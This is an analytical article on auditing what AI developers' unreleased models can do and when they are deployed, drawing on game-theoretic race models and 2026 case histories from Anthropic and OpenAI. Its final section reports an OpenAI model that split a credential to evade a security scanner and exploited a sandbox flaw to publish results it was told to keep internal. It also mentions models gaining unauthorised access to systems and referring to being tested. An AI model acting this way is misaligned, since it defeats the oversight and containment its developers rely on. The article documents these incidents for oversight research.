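# Transparency audits of AI developers: verifying what their systems can do and whether they have been launched

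## What a transparency audit is and what it has to establish

A transparency audit is an independent check of what an AI developer says about its own systems, using non-public evidence. It concerns two facts that the developer could otherwise keep to itself. The first is programme capability, meaning what the developer's most capable system can do, whether or not anyone outside the company has access to it. The second is launch status, meaning how far a system has gone into use, from training through work inside the company to general release. The term is not settled. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a wider activity that also covers a company's security and its safeguards against misuse. A transparency audit is roughly the part of that activity that deals with which systems exist and who is using them.

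Such a check is needed because companies use their strongest models internally first and never sell some of them. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described an unreleased system called "Model 2" in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), it appeared stronger than Mythos, the top of the company's range. Anthropic's staff were using it heavily for coding, generating data and agentic work (tasks a model carries out by itself over many steps), and the company had no plan to release it. Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory versions it does not intend to release. Outsiders know about Model 2 because Anthropic wrote about it. The report came out on 14 August but covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon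 filters off*.

The deployment lag is the time between a capability existing inside a company and outsiders being able to observe it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, puts the period of internal use before release at weeks or months for the most advanced models. For Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusual skill at cyberattack, it puts the period at six weeks or more before the announcement. If a model is never released, this period has no set end. Companies also have a motive to wait, because a model that speeds up their own research would do the same for their competitors, as AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* points out. In the interviews behind *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 researchers gave a clear answer on what companies would do with models capable of AI research;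 half expected companies to keep them internal, and a fifth expected public release. This is a small sample of opinion, though it comes from people close to the work.

### Declaration, attestation, evaluation and audit

People discussing these facts often confuse four things, which an invented claim can help separate. Suppose a developer called Northfield says, "our best model is not yet in use."

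When Northfield posts the sentence on its blog, it is making a declaration, which is a developer's own statement about its systems to the public or a regulator. Real declarations are longer, such as the system card Anthropic publishes with each model it releases and its risk reports, which cover the company's systems as a whole. Northfield's sentence commits it to very little. "Best" could mean best on one benchmark, and "in use" could mean used by paying customers, so the sentence would not be plainly false even if hundreds of engineers worked with the model every day. It still has some value, because a regulator or journalist can quote it back to the company later.

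An attestation is a formal statement by the developer that a particular fact is true, for which others can hold it to account. For example, a named officer of Northfield might sign a statement that on 1 October no employee, contractor or customer had access, except for testing, to a model that scores higher than the company's released model on a listed set of tests. The specific wording leaves less room for evasion, and signing a false statement carries whatever penalty the law or a contract sets. But outsiders still have no new evidence, so they have more reason to believe Northfield only to the extent that its officers fear the penalty.

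A model evaluation supplies a different kind of evidence. Testers give the model tasks and score the results. If Northfield lets an outside organisation do this, the testers learn, within limits, what this one model can do. They cannot tell from its answers whether Northfield has a better model on another computing cluster, or whether staff are already using that model.

Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets a standard. It may include evaluation, which measures something, and verification, which checks whether one specific claim is true. At Northfield, the auditor would ask for the list of training runs, the logs of who called which model and the division of computing power between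 models, and would interview staff. If the logs record four hundred engineers calling the new model every working day, the claim is false, even if its author made it honestly. How much confidence an audit can give depends on how much the auditor took on trust, and Brundage and colleagues use this to sort audits into four assurance levels.

Proposals of this kind are older than the systems they would now apply to. In 2020, Miles Brundage and a large group of co-authors published a report on how outsiders could verify developers' claims. OpenAI listed ten mechanisms when it announced the report. The first was third-party auditing, but the recommendation was only that a task force research how to conduct and fund it. The announcement's four sample questions concern a user's privacy, an accident with an autonomous vehicle, academics who lack industry's computers, and competitors who might cut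 corners. None concerns a developer holding back a stronger system from sale.

Three years later, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues identified five kinds of audit in *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*: evaluations of AI systems, security audits, deployment audits, training design audits and governance audits. Deployment audits are the closest to an audit of launch status. They assess a plan to give a category of people access to a system, such as a laboratory's employees, external auditors or the public, and Sharkey and colleagues wanted one before each new stage of access. An auditor of launch status instead has to find out whether access has already been given, and the company may not want to disclose this.

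Sharkey and colleagues wrote for Apollo Research, a London organisation that tests advanced models for deception and dangerous capabilities. In *Theories of Change for AI Auditing*, Apollo Research said it intended to act as an external auditor. METR, a non-profit research group, measures what AI systems can do unaided and reviews developers' risk assessments. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests models, some before release. Brundage and colleagues credit it and its American counterpart with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

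### The stages of launch status

| Stage | Who uses the model | What outsiders can observe |
|---|---|---|
| In training | Researchers who test it as it develops | Nothing |
| Internal deployment | The developer's own staff and systems, for real work | Nothing, unless the company or a leak reveals it |
| Open to selected outsiders | Chosen customers, partners or testers | Whatever those outsiders are free to tell |
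| General release | Anyone who signs up | The behaviour of the product |

A model can be at several of these stages at once. In its risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic described heavy internal use, a limited preview for certain customers, and no general access. The public had first heard of the model through a leak in March 2026, when selected customers were already testing it (The Decoder, *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"*, 2026). So "launched" could refer to the day staff began working with the model, the day the first customer did, the day it was announced, or a later general release. The earliest of these dates matters to someone worried about what an AI agent might do on a company's own network, while a competitor for the same customers can wait for a later one.

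Developers also save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and the one that staff first use may differ from the one that customers eventually get. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) observe in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers further train and redeploy internal systems so continuously that there may be no natural moment to report on them. An auditor who wants a launch date therefore has to specify the checkpoint, the users and the purpose.

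Not every model passes through the whole sequence. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) distinguishes models that companies use internally before releasing them from models that they only ever use internally. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that, besides Model 2, Anthropic's August report describes a "Model 1", broadly similar to the Mythos models, which the company did not expect to deploy widely even among its own staff.

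Writers disagree about what "internal deployment" covers, and this affects audits. Meta applies the term only to models available exclusively to its own personnel. Charnock and colleagues count any model that does privileged work inside the company, such as AI research, generating training data or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can use it too. Under Meta's definition, Mythos Preview would have stopped being an internal deployment as soon as the first customer had access, although Anthropic's staff kept using it heavily. The broader sense, use by the developer's own staff and systems for real work, is more useful to an auditor. Legal definitions differ from both.

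### Programme capability and the released product

Anyone can test a product on general release, but the developer may have a more capable model that it hasn't released. One researcher in the 2026 interviews described a developer that trains a large base model, keeps it, and sells a distilled version (a smaller, cheaper model trained to imitate it). Testing the smaller model shows the minimum the company is capable of, but gives little indication of how much more capable the original is.

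Safeguards can hide part of what the same underlying model does. IFLScience reported that the publicly released Claude Fable 5 blocks entire topic areas, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers received Mythos 5, a similar model with somewhat looser safeguards. A tester who asks Fable 5 for help with an attack learns only that the request is blocked. For this reason, evaluators sometimes work with versions that the public never sees. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes tests, including some by the UK AI Security Institute, that deliberately ran Claude models without their cyber safeguards.

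Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a system's absolute capabilities, which are everything it could do given any tools and access, from its contextual capabilities, which are what it can do now with the tools and access it has. In their example, a chatbot saved on a disk that nobody has loaded has the absolute capability to hold a conversation but not the contextual capability. A release changes what a system can reach and who can reach it. Programme capability is close to absolute capability, while a product test measures contextual capability.

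Even when auditors have the right model, its score depends on how they test it. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability through tools, prompts, computing budget or further training. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. A developer's staff may have a better harness and a far larger computing budget than any customer, so the same model can do more for them. Evaluators often express the result as a time horizon, the length of task that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They measure a task's length by how long a skilled person needs to do it. Models may also behave differently when they are being tested. The Information reported that references to being tested appeared more often in Mythos's output than in its predecessors'.

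The most awkward case for an auditor is a company that has no good measure of what its own model can do. Anthropic wrote in its August report that it was less confident in its assessment than before, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. Xataka's *Anthropic ha construido un modelo mejor que Mythos* adds that the company had not run its full set of tests on Model 2 because it did not intend to release the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* records that, earlier in the year, Anthropic had based a judgement about Claude Opus 4.6 primarily on a survey of 16 of its own staff. An auditor can verify that the survey took place and that Anthropic reported the answers faithfully, but somebody still has to measure the model to find out what it can do.

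### Correctness and completeness

A declaration can be incorrect, meaning that something the developer declared is false, or incomplete, meaning that it omits something the developer should have declared. For example, Northfield's declaration would be correct but incomplete if it listed three models, described each one accurately, and left out a fourth.

An auditor can check correctness by pulling the logs and repeating the tests for each model on the list. Any errors may be honest mistakes. The Next Web reported that Anthropic's filters against biological weapons, in place since May 2025, did not run on a large body of contractors' chats until April 2026. Anyone at the company who said during those eleven months that the filters covered all use would have been wrong, perhaps without knowing it.

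An auditor cannot establish that a company has declared all its models by checking only the ones it declared. A single undeclared model would make the declaration incomplete, and the company controls the machines that would hold it. Congressman Greg Casar faced a similar problem when Anthropic, which had reviewed 141,006 runs, disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. In a follow-up letter from his office, Casar asked what period, models and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The second answer is of little use without the first, because even a perfect search of those runs would not show whether incidents had occurred in others.

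A narrow scope can also have the same effect as an omission. The Anthropic judgement that METR reviewed covered only Opus 4.6 and less capable models. A claim with those limits can be accurate and still not apply to a more capable model that the same developer has.

The auditor's best hope of finding undeclared models is a total that somebody recorded for another purpose. Suppose Northfield's data centres logged 50 million chip-hours in a quarter and the declared models account for 47 million. The auditor can ask what the other 3 million did. This method catches large secret training runs more easily than small ones, though even a modest amount of further training can noticeably improve an existing model. It also misses machines that Northfield rents elsewhere under another name. Charnock and colleagues expect much of the cost of reporting on internal models to fall at the start, when a company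 must build and reconcile an inventory of them, which suggests that they do not assume every developer already keeps one.

### Who wants the facts

A regulator needs to know what is running inside the company, what it can do in dangerous fields and which safeguards are in place, and can receive the details in confidence. A defence or cybersecurity agency wants warning of a model that can break into networks before criminals have anything similar, so the length of the deployment lag matters to it. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer from Apollo Research, suggests that companies could give governments transparency about internal systems in exchange for access to energy and help with security.

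Customers mostly care about the product. Silas Alberti of the coding company Cognition told The Information that evaluations matter for "convincing customers that our products are better at their use case". Investors and insurers also care about unreleased models, because an incident with one could ruin the company. A coarse answer may be enough for the public, such as a broad description of how the capabilities of internal models differ from those of public ones, which is one of the four disclosures that Charnock and colleagues prioritize.

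Rivals are the hard case because they would like to know how strong a developer's best system is and how fast it is improving, and the developer wants to keep that secret. Charnock and colleagues warn that public evidence of a large shift of computing power towards internal use could push competitors to speed up their own shift. Like Brundage and colleagues, they propose giving the details to regulators or trusted third parties and a summary to the public.

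### Voluntary and mandatory audits

In a voluntary audit, the company decides whether to give auditors access. Brundage and colleagues describe the usual arrangement as a private contract whose terms outsiders seldom see, and which gives the developer considerable influence over the audit's timing and scope and the publication of its results. Voluntary audits can still involve extensive access. Charnock and colleagues mention that David Rein, a METR researcher, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Four companies have since let METR assess their most capable internal models. An outside evaluator who works within a company for a period, with some of the access its staff have, is called an embedded assessor. However, a company with something to hide can decline an audit, and Brundage and colleagues add that firms that do take part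 take on burdens that the others avoid.

A mandatory audit removes that choice, because the law specifies who must submit to it, what the auditor may see and what happens if a company refuses. Under a mandatory declaration, by contrast, the company only has to disclose information. Charnock and colleagues read California's SB 53 as requiring developers to publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of their risk assessments, without directly requiring third-party evaluation.

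The usual objection to mandatory audits, that the science is too young, is much weaker for launch status than for capability figures. Sharkey and colleagues thought in 2023 that audits against fixed rules were premature in many areas because the standards were still emerging, and Apollo Research listed false confidence among the dangers of auditing in general. The objection is serious for capability figures, since even the developer may lack a good test. But an auditor with the access logs doesn't need a mature science of evaluation to find out whether four hundred engineers used a model on a given day.

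## Whether revealing capability makes a race safer: three models

Telling rivals how strong a developer's best system is could backfire if they respond by cutting corners to catch up. Charnock and colleagues raised a version of this worry when they warned about revealing shifts in computing power. Three game-theory models of technology races give different answers. In one from 2013, public knowledge of capability usually makes a disaster more likely. In one from 2023, the effect depends on how much luck there is in the race. In one from September 2026, companies can slow down only because they can see what their rivals are doing, unless the danger is great enough to deter them anyway.

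### One choice and a certain winner

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability c between 0 and a maximum µ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

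A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When µ is large, differences in capability mostly decide who wins, so a team gains little by skimping on precautions, but when µ is small, skimping can easily turn a loser into a winner.

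Each team chooses its safety level once. Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. They do this under three conditions. With no information, a team doesn't know anyone's capability, including its own. With private information, it knows only its own. With public information, every team knows every team's capability.

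An example with two teams shows how public information raises the risk. Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.2 and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the trailing team could win by choosing a level just under 0.4. Winning that way would be worth almost 0.4 to the trailing team, while letting the leader win would be worth only 0.3 (a 0.6 chance of success, valued at half), so it would undercut the leader. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.4, where undercutting and losing are both worth 0.2 to the trailing team. In general, the leader chooses a safety level of s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead and e is enmity. In this example, the chance of disaster is 60%, and if the lead were only 0.1 it would be 80%.

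Under private information a strong team can afford to be careful, because it probably faces a weaker rival. Only weak teams take large risks, so a risky winner requires both teams to be weak. Under public information it is enough for the two teams to be close. As µ grows, the chance that both teams are weak shrinks with the square of µ, but the chance that they are close shrinks only in proportion to µ. The formulas in the paper give these probabilities of disaster:

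| Case | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
| Five teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest in every row, but an audit cannot create it. Armstrong and colleagues thought in 2013 that AI researchers were effectively ignorant, since nobody knew how hard the problem was. Companies that test and sell their models now know much more about their own capabilities, so an audit should be judged by comparing private with public information. The results of that comparison are mixed, despite the warning in the paper's summary that information increases the danger. With low enmity and a small µ, making the information public reduces the risk from 78% to 67%. With five teams it makes almost no difference,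 and the number of competitors matters far more. Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to share information when capability matters little and enmity is low, and note that secrecy can get in the way of building trust.

### When the stronger side can lose

The 2013 result depends heavily on the rule that the highest score always wins. If two teams are level, the smallest cut in safety turns a tie into a certain victory, so each has a strong reason to make it. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, keep most of the set-up but replace this rule. Their players are two states developing a dangerous military technology, such as a powerful AI system. State i has a performance level k_i, again capability minus safety, and its chance of beating state j is

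e^(m·k_i) / (e^(m·k_i) + e^(m·k_j)).

The parameter m measures how decisive the race is. At m = 0, each state has an even chance of winning whatever it does, and as m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 one. Suppose two states are level and one lowers its safety by 0.1. Its chance of winning rises from 50% to 100% in the 2013 model, to about 65% with m = 6, and to about 55% with m = 2, which may not be worth the extra danger.

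Revealing capabilities now makes states compete less if they learn that they are far apart, but cut corners if they learn that they are close. In a very decisive race with high enmity, the harm from close races outweighs the benefit, as it did in the 2013 model. But when luck plays a larger part, even states that know they are close gain little from taking risks. Public information also stops a weak state from gambling out of ignorance of how it compares with its rivals. For one set of values (µ = 1.44 and enmity 0.9), Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public information is safer than private information when m is below 6 and more dangerous when m is above 6. Complete ignorance is still always at least as safe as private knowledge.

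Emery-Xu and colleagues give a historical example that is relevant to audits because it involves an unverified declaration. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States quickly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned its mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. By 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible information about the Soviet programme might have prevented the build-up. They use Sputnik as an example of publicity doing harm. Its launch in 1957 showed the United States that it had a close rival, and President Eisenhower gave new priority to an American satellite programme that he had not been hurrying.

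These cases illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence for it. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one race for each combination of gap (large or small) and information (public or private), and the races differed in many other ways. The missile case is also mainly about how many weapons were built, whereas the model is about states sacrificing safety to finish first.

Applying the model to AI requires a guess about m, which nobody has measured. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low early in a technology's development and to rise as the path to success becomes clearer, as happened with the atomic bomb. They also expect it to be high when a technology is an iteration of an existing one, which describes much of the work on successive AI models. Publicity that helps at one stage could therefore become harmful later. In an informal summary, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager noted that leading AI laboratories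 regularly published capability results while still investing in safety, contrary to what the 2013 model would predict. They also warned against relying too much on any one model, including their own.

### When rivals can see and respond

In both of these models a team chooses its safety level once, so it cannot promise to be careful for as long as its rival is careful. Real developers can make that kind of conditional choice. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, both indicated that they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too. Such a pause would depend on whether each company could tell that the others had kept to it.

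*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) models two firms that each develop their technology at a speed between 0 and 1, which they can change at any moment. A safety threshold, which could stand for the state of alignment research or the preparedness of institutions, rises at a fixed speed g below 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the threshold. Once it is above, a disaster can strike at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which disasters occur.

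Racing means developing at speed 1. Pacing along the threshold means both firms develop at speed g, so capability never gets ahead of safety. Until a disaster, a firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and fall with its rival's at rate β. Each firm discounts future profits at rate r. There is no finish line, so a firm that is slightly behind still earns money.

Fudenberg and Koh then add a lag L between when a firm develops a capability and when its rival sees it, a formal counterpart of the deployment lag. Suppose both firms have agreed to pace, and one secretly starts racing. Its rival keeps pacing for a time L before it notices, and by then the cheating firm has a lead of (1 − g)L. The rival then races too, but it never closes the gap because neither firm can go faster than 1. The cheating firm keeps its extra profits until a disaster happens.

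Proposition 4 of the paper states when joint pacing can be a Nash equilibrium. It uses an "effective hazard", the constant hazard that would make perpetual racing from the threshold worth what it is actually worth. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, the effective hazard is simply that number. There are three regions:

- **Low risk.** If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), no lag is short enough to sustain pacing. Either firm would do better by racing, even if its rival saw it quickly.
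- **Intermediate risk.** If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), and the actual hazard always stays below (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing only if L is no longer than a limit L*. At that limit B(L*) = P(0).
- **High risk.** If the effective hazard is at least (1 − g)α, firms can sustain pacing at every lag, because fear of a disaster is enough to deter cheating.

P(0) is the value to a firm of pacing forever, and B(L) is the value of racing against a rival that notices after a delay of L. In the intermediate region, each firm paces until it sees a rival racing, and then races forever. The threat of this response sustains pacing only if cheating is worth no more than continuing to pace, or B(L) ≤ P(0).

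Both firms racing is also a Nash equilibrium at every lag and in every region. Even instant transparency would therefore make restraint possible but would not guarantee it, because a firm that expects the other to race would still have reason to race.

### How long a lag pacing can survive

With a constant hazard λ above the threshold, the two values become:

P(0) = 1 / (r − g(α − β))

B(L) = (1 − e^(−aL)) / a + e^(−aL) / b

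where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ. The first part of B(L) comes from the period when the rival is still pacing, and the second from the period after it starts to race.

This example uses α = 0.5, β = 0.3, g = 0.5 and r = 0.3. These values are illustrative, and nobody has estimated the parameters for real AI companies. At these values, one more unit of capability raises a firm's own profits by about 65% and cuts its rival's by about 26%, while the safety threshold moves at half the maximum speed of development.

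Pacing is then worth P(0) = 1/0.2 = 5. At a hazard of 0.15, a is 0.10 and b is 0.25, which gives B(L) = 10 − 6e^(−0.1L). With a lag of one unit, cheating is worth about 4.57, so a firm does better by pacing. With a lag of three units it is worth about 5.56, so the firm does better by cheating. The two values are equal when e^(−0.1L) = 5/6, or L ≈ 1.82. The same calculation at other hazards gives:

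| Hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which firms can sustain pacing |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | None |
| 0.12 | 0.68 |
| 0.15 | 1.82 |
| 0.20 | 4.62 |
| 0.24 | 11.5 |
| 0.25 or more | Any lag |

So the benefit of an audit depends on how dangerous the technology is. Cutting the lag from three units to one would make pacing sustainable at a hazard of 0.15. It would not change whether pacing is sustainable at 0.05, where firms race anyway, or at 0.20, where a lag of three units is already short enough. The parties may also disagree about the hazard, and a company that thinks it is 0.05 has no reason to pace, however good the monitoring is.

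The time units do not correspond to weeks or months, so the figure of 1.82 cannot be compared with the deployment lag of an actual model such as Mythos Preview. But a shorter lag also limits the lead a real company can build unseen. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example through embedded assessors.

### The objection that transparency feeds racing

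The models' results differ partly because competitors use information differently in them. In the 2013 and 2023 models, a team makes a single decision and uses information to judge how hard it must compete. In the September 2026 model, a firm can use information to make its restraint depend on its rival's. Emery-Xu and colleagues had already recognised that single-decision models leave this out, and suggested studying races that unfold over time and allow agreements, where information might help states cooperate.

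The models also differ in the prize. A disaster is bad for everyone in all three, but in the earlier two a single winner takes the prize, so a small advantage near the end can be worth a large risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, both firms keep earning, and a small lead brings only somewhat higher profits. If L is very long, a firm in their model can race for most of the period that matters before its rival reacts. In this respect, the model is then close to a race with only one choice.

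Much of the disagreement about audits therefore depends on whether AI development has a finish line. Today's companies release one model after another, watch each other closely and earn money without being first. This is closer to what Fudenberg and Koh describe. But someone who expects the first company to automate AI research to gain a permanent advantage has reason to take the 2013 result seriously, especially if several companies believe they are close to that point. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, which the AI 2040 plan for verification between governments addresses. High enmity and a belief in a decisive prize would be bigger problems there.

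Transparency can have drawbacks even when firms can respond to each other. In *Racing to Ruin*, from July 2026, stopping is irreversible and a firm learns that its rival has stopped only after a random delay. Each firm would prefer to stop second, after confirming that its rival has stopped, and faster detection reduces the downside of waiting. When firms have an intermediate level of trust that their rival is rational and would stop, better monitoring can at first destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, because each now prefers to wait. Once detection is fast enough, early stopping becomes sustainable again. Fudenberg and Koh call transparency "double-edged" for this reason. The danger comes from partial improvements and is not a reason to keep monitoring poor. When firms detect a stop very slowly, there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and a disaster is certain.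 If trust is low enough, that is the only possible outcome.

An auditor can also learn more than it tells rivals. In the 2013 model, the harm comes from teams knowing exactly how close they are. In the September 2026 model, a firm needs to know only whether its rival has departed from the agreed pace. An auditor could therefore examine the detailed figures in confidence and tell competitors only whether the firm has kept to that pace. This would give up little of the deterrent effect and reveal much less about the gap, though a firm could still infer something from its rival's compliance. None of the three models includes such an auditor, so this suggestion goes beyond what they prove, but it is the most promising answer to the objection.

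### People playing a race game

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave when they can see a rival's progress. They recruited 471 participants online and analysed the decisions of 338 of them, in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company racing against one other, and both chose safe or unsafe development in every round. A safe choice moved a player forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe choices also paid more in each round, whatever the other player did.

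The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who was further ahead won a prize of 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split it. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from the race. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe development, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

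From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, 55.8% when it was 60% and 56.4% when it was 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered a prediction that people would play more safely at 90% than at 60%, but the data did not support it. Participants' general willingness to take risks, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict unsafe choices either.

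They then explored what did predict players' choices, and the clearest pattern was that players responded to each other. In the full statistical models, when a player's own last choice had been safe and the race position was average, an opponent's unsafe choice in the previous round nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafe development next. The estimate was weaker in the type of analysis they had planned in advance and narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.057).

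The experiment gives some support to the idea that people take risks to catch up, but only in some situations, and the evidence is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen safely, each extra step ahead reduced the odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one full model (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for the player's first choice, the effect was smaller and not significant (p = 0.113). After choosing unsafely themselves, players who were further ahead tended to be slightly more likely to do so again.

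It also cannot settle whether transparency helps, because every participant saw their opponent's last choice, payoff, accumulated risk and progress. A direct test would need a second group whose members saw only their own position, or saw their rival's after a delay. The setback also hit only the player who took the risk, whereas a disaster in the formal models hurts everyone. Still, the tendency to copy an opponent could spread unsafe behaviour through a visible race, but it could also make pacing possible when both sides start carefully. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) repeats the game with language models as players and reports that their policies were more extreme than people's.

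### What the models leave out

The formal models treat the information conditions as fixed, but developers partly choose them. A company might exaggerate its progress to attract investors or discourage competitors, or understate it to avoid a response. Emery-Xu and colleagues list voluntary disclosure and espionage among the factors their model omits. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, in which case companies would disclose least when the lag matters most.

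The September 2026 model also assumes that danger begins when a firm releases an AI system publicly, so an unreleased system creates neither risk nor profit. This leaves out the accidents that could happen while staff use a powerful unreleased system for months, and the advantage a company gains when such a system speeds up its research. An audit of internal deployment would matter for both reasons, even if it did nothing to slow the race.

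For an auditor, the most important thing the models leave out is that capability figures are noisy and open to dispute. In the models, when a capability is revealed, everyone learns one exact number and accepts it. For a real system, the number depends on the harness and the elicitation, and two honest testers can get different results. Under the strategy that sustains pacing at intermediate risk, one false reading that a rival has sped up would start a permanent race.

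Firms could avoid false alarms by ignoring small discrepancies, but this gives a cheating firm more time. In a rough extension of the worked example, a firm that races pulls away from the agreed path by 0.5 units of capability per unit of time. If the parties ignore any discrepancy below 0.25, it can race for an extra half unit of time before anyone objects. At a hazard of 0.15, this cuts the longest tolerable lag in observing its progress from about 1.82 to 1.32. If the parties can agree on capability only to within 1 unit, the extra delay is two units of time, which exceeds the 1.82 limit, so no audit would be fast enough to sustain pacing.

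## Verifying launch status: Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's unreleased models

Whether anyone used a model on a given day is a matter of fact that the company's own records will often show, whereas honest testers can disagree about how capable the model is. The hard parts are deciding what counts as use and making sure the records cover every model. Anthropic and OpenAI published enough in 2026 for outsiders to reconstruct parts of the histories of four models, none of which has a single launch date.

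### Claude Mythos Preview

The main source on Claude Mythos Preview is Anthropic's *System Card*, dated 7 April 2026. Anthropic had previously let its staff use a new checkpoint as soon as tests during training suggested it was ready. Mythos Preview looked so capable in training that the company added a 24-hour review, during which only a small group could test the model and it was kept out of agentic tools such as Claude Code. Research leadership then considered the group's findings and lifted the block. Anthropic first made an early version available for internal use on 24 February.

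It is less clear when outside access began. Anthropic gave the model to external testers, including government organisations, and ran a small pilot with outside partners, but the system card doesn't date either. After the leak in March, Anthropic confirmed that it had built the model and that selected customers were testing it, so outside access began no later than that month. Anthropic formally announced the model on 7 April, 42 days after the first internal use. It offered access to organisations that maintain important software infrastructure, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

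Anthropic used "release" in two senses in the same document. It wrote that it had decided to release Claude Mythos Preview to a small number of partners, and two pages later that the model had not been released. Both statements are accurate if "release" means any outside access in the first and general sale in the second.

Later models also complicate Mythos Preview's launch status. When Anthropic assessed the newer Claude Opus 4.8, it still named Mythos Preview as its most capable model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 followed in June, and Anthropic describes them as two configurations of a new model. Because Fable 5 reached the public that month, someone who treats the whole Mythos line as one system could date its general release to June, though they would find no general release of Mythos Preview if they tracked each model separately.

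The name "Mythos Preview" covers several checkpoints. Anthropic recorded a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions, and changed the training several times in response. The version that staff started using in February was therefore an earlier one, and it behaved worse than the final version that the system card mainly describes.

### OpenAI's long-horizon model

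OpenAI built a model to work on its own for very long periods. Around May 2026, the company announced that an internal model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The announcement made the model's existence public, but OpenAI did not disclose what had happened inside the company until 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

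OpenAI had given a limited group of staff access to the model and monitored what it did. The model repeatedly worked around restrictions. In one case it split a login credential in two so a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused access, built new tests and a new monitoring system, and then restored limited access, which had been in place for several weeks by 20 July. OpenAI did not give dates for the first use, the pause or the restoration, so outsiders cannot calculate the deployment lag.

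Some evidence of the model was already public. In an internal evaluation, the model worked on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to the company's Slack. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and then submitted its method to the contest's public GitHub page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had seen it, and several later records cite it. The submission is good evidence that the model was running but weak evidence that it was deployed internally, because it was taking a test at the time.

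### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

In August, before releasing Astra, OpenAI described it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* as an upcoming model that might reach the company's "Critical" level of cyberattack capability. Staff were already using Astra models before the release, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The models first had to pass an alignment evaluation, and OpenAI restricted their use for an initial period before making them more widely available inside the company as coding agents. The system card doesn't give dates for these steps.

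On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) promised the most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first. OpenAI declined to name the testers, Fortune (2026) reported. It released the model on 3 September. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, a limited set of organisations got access that day, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers would get it over the following days. For Enterprise customers, access was off until an administrator turned it on. The released version refused advanced security tasks, such as writing code to prove that a vulnerability could be exploited.

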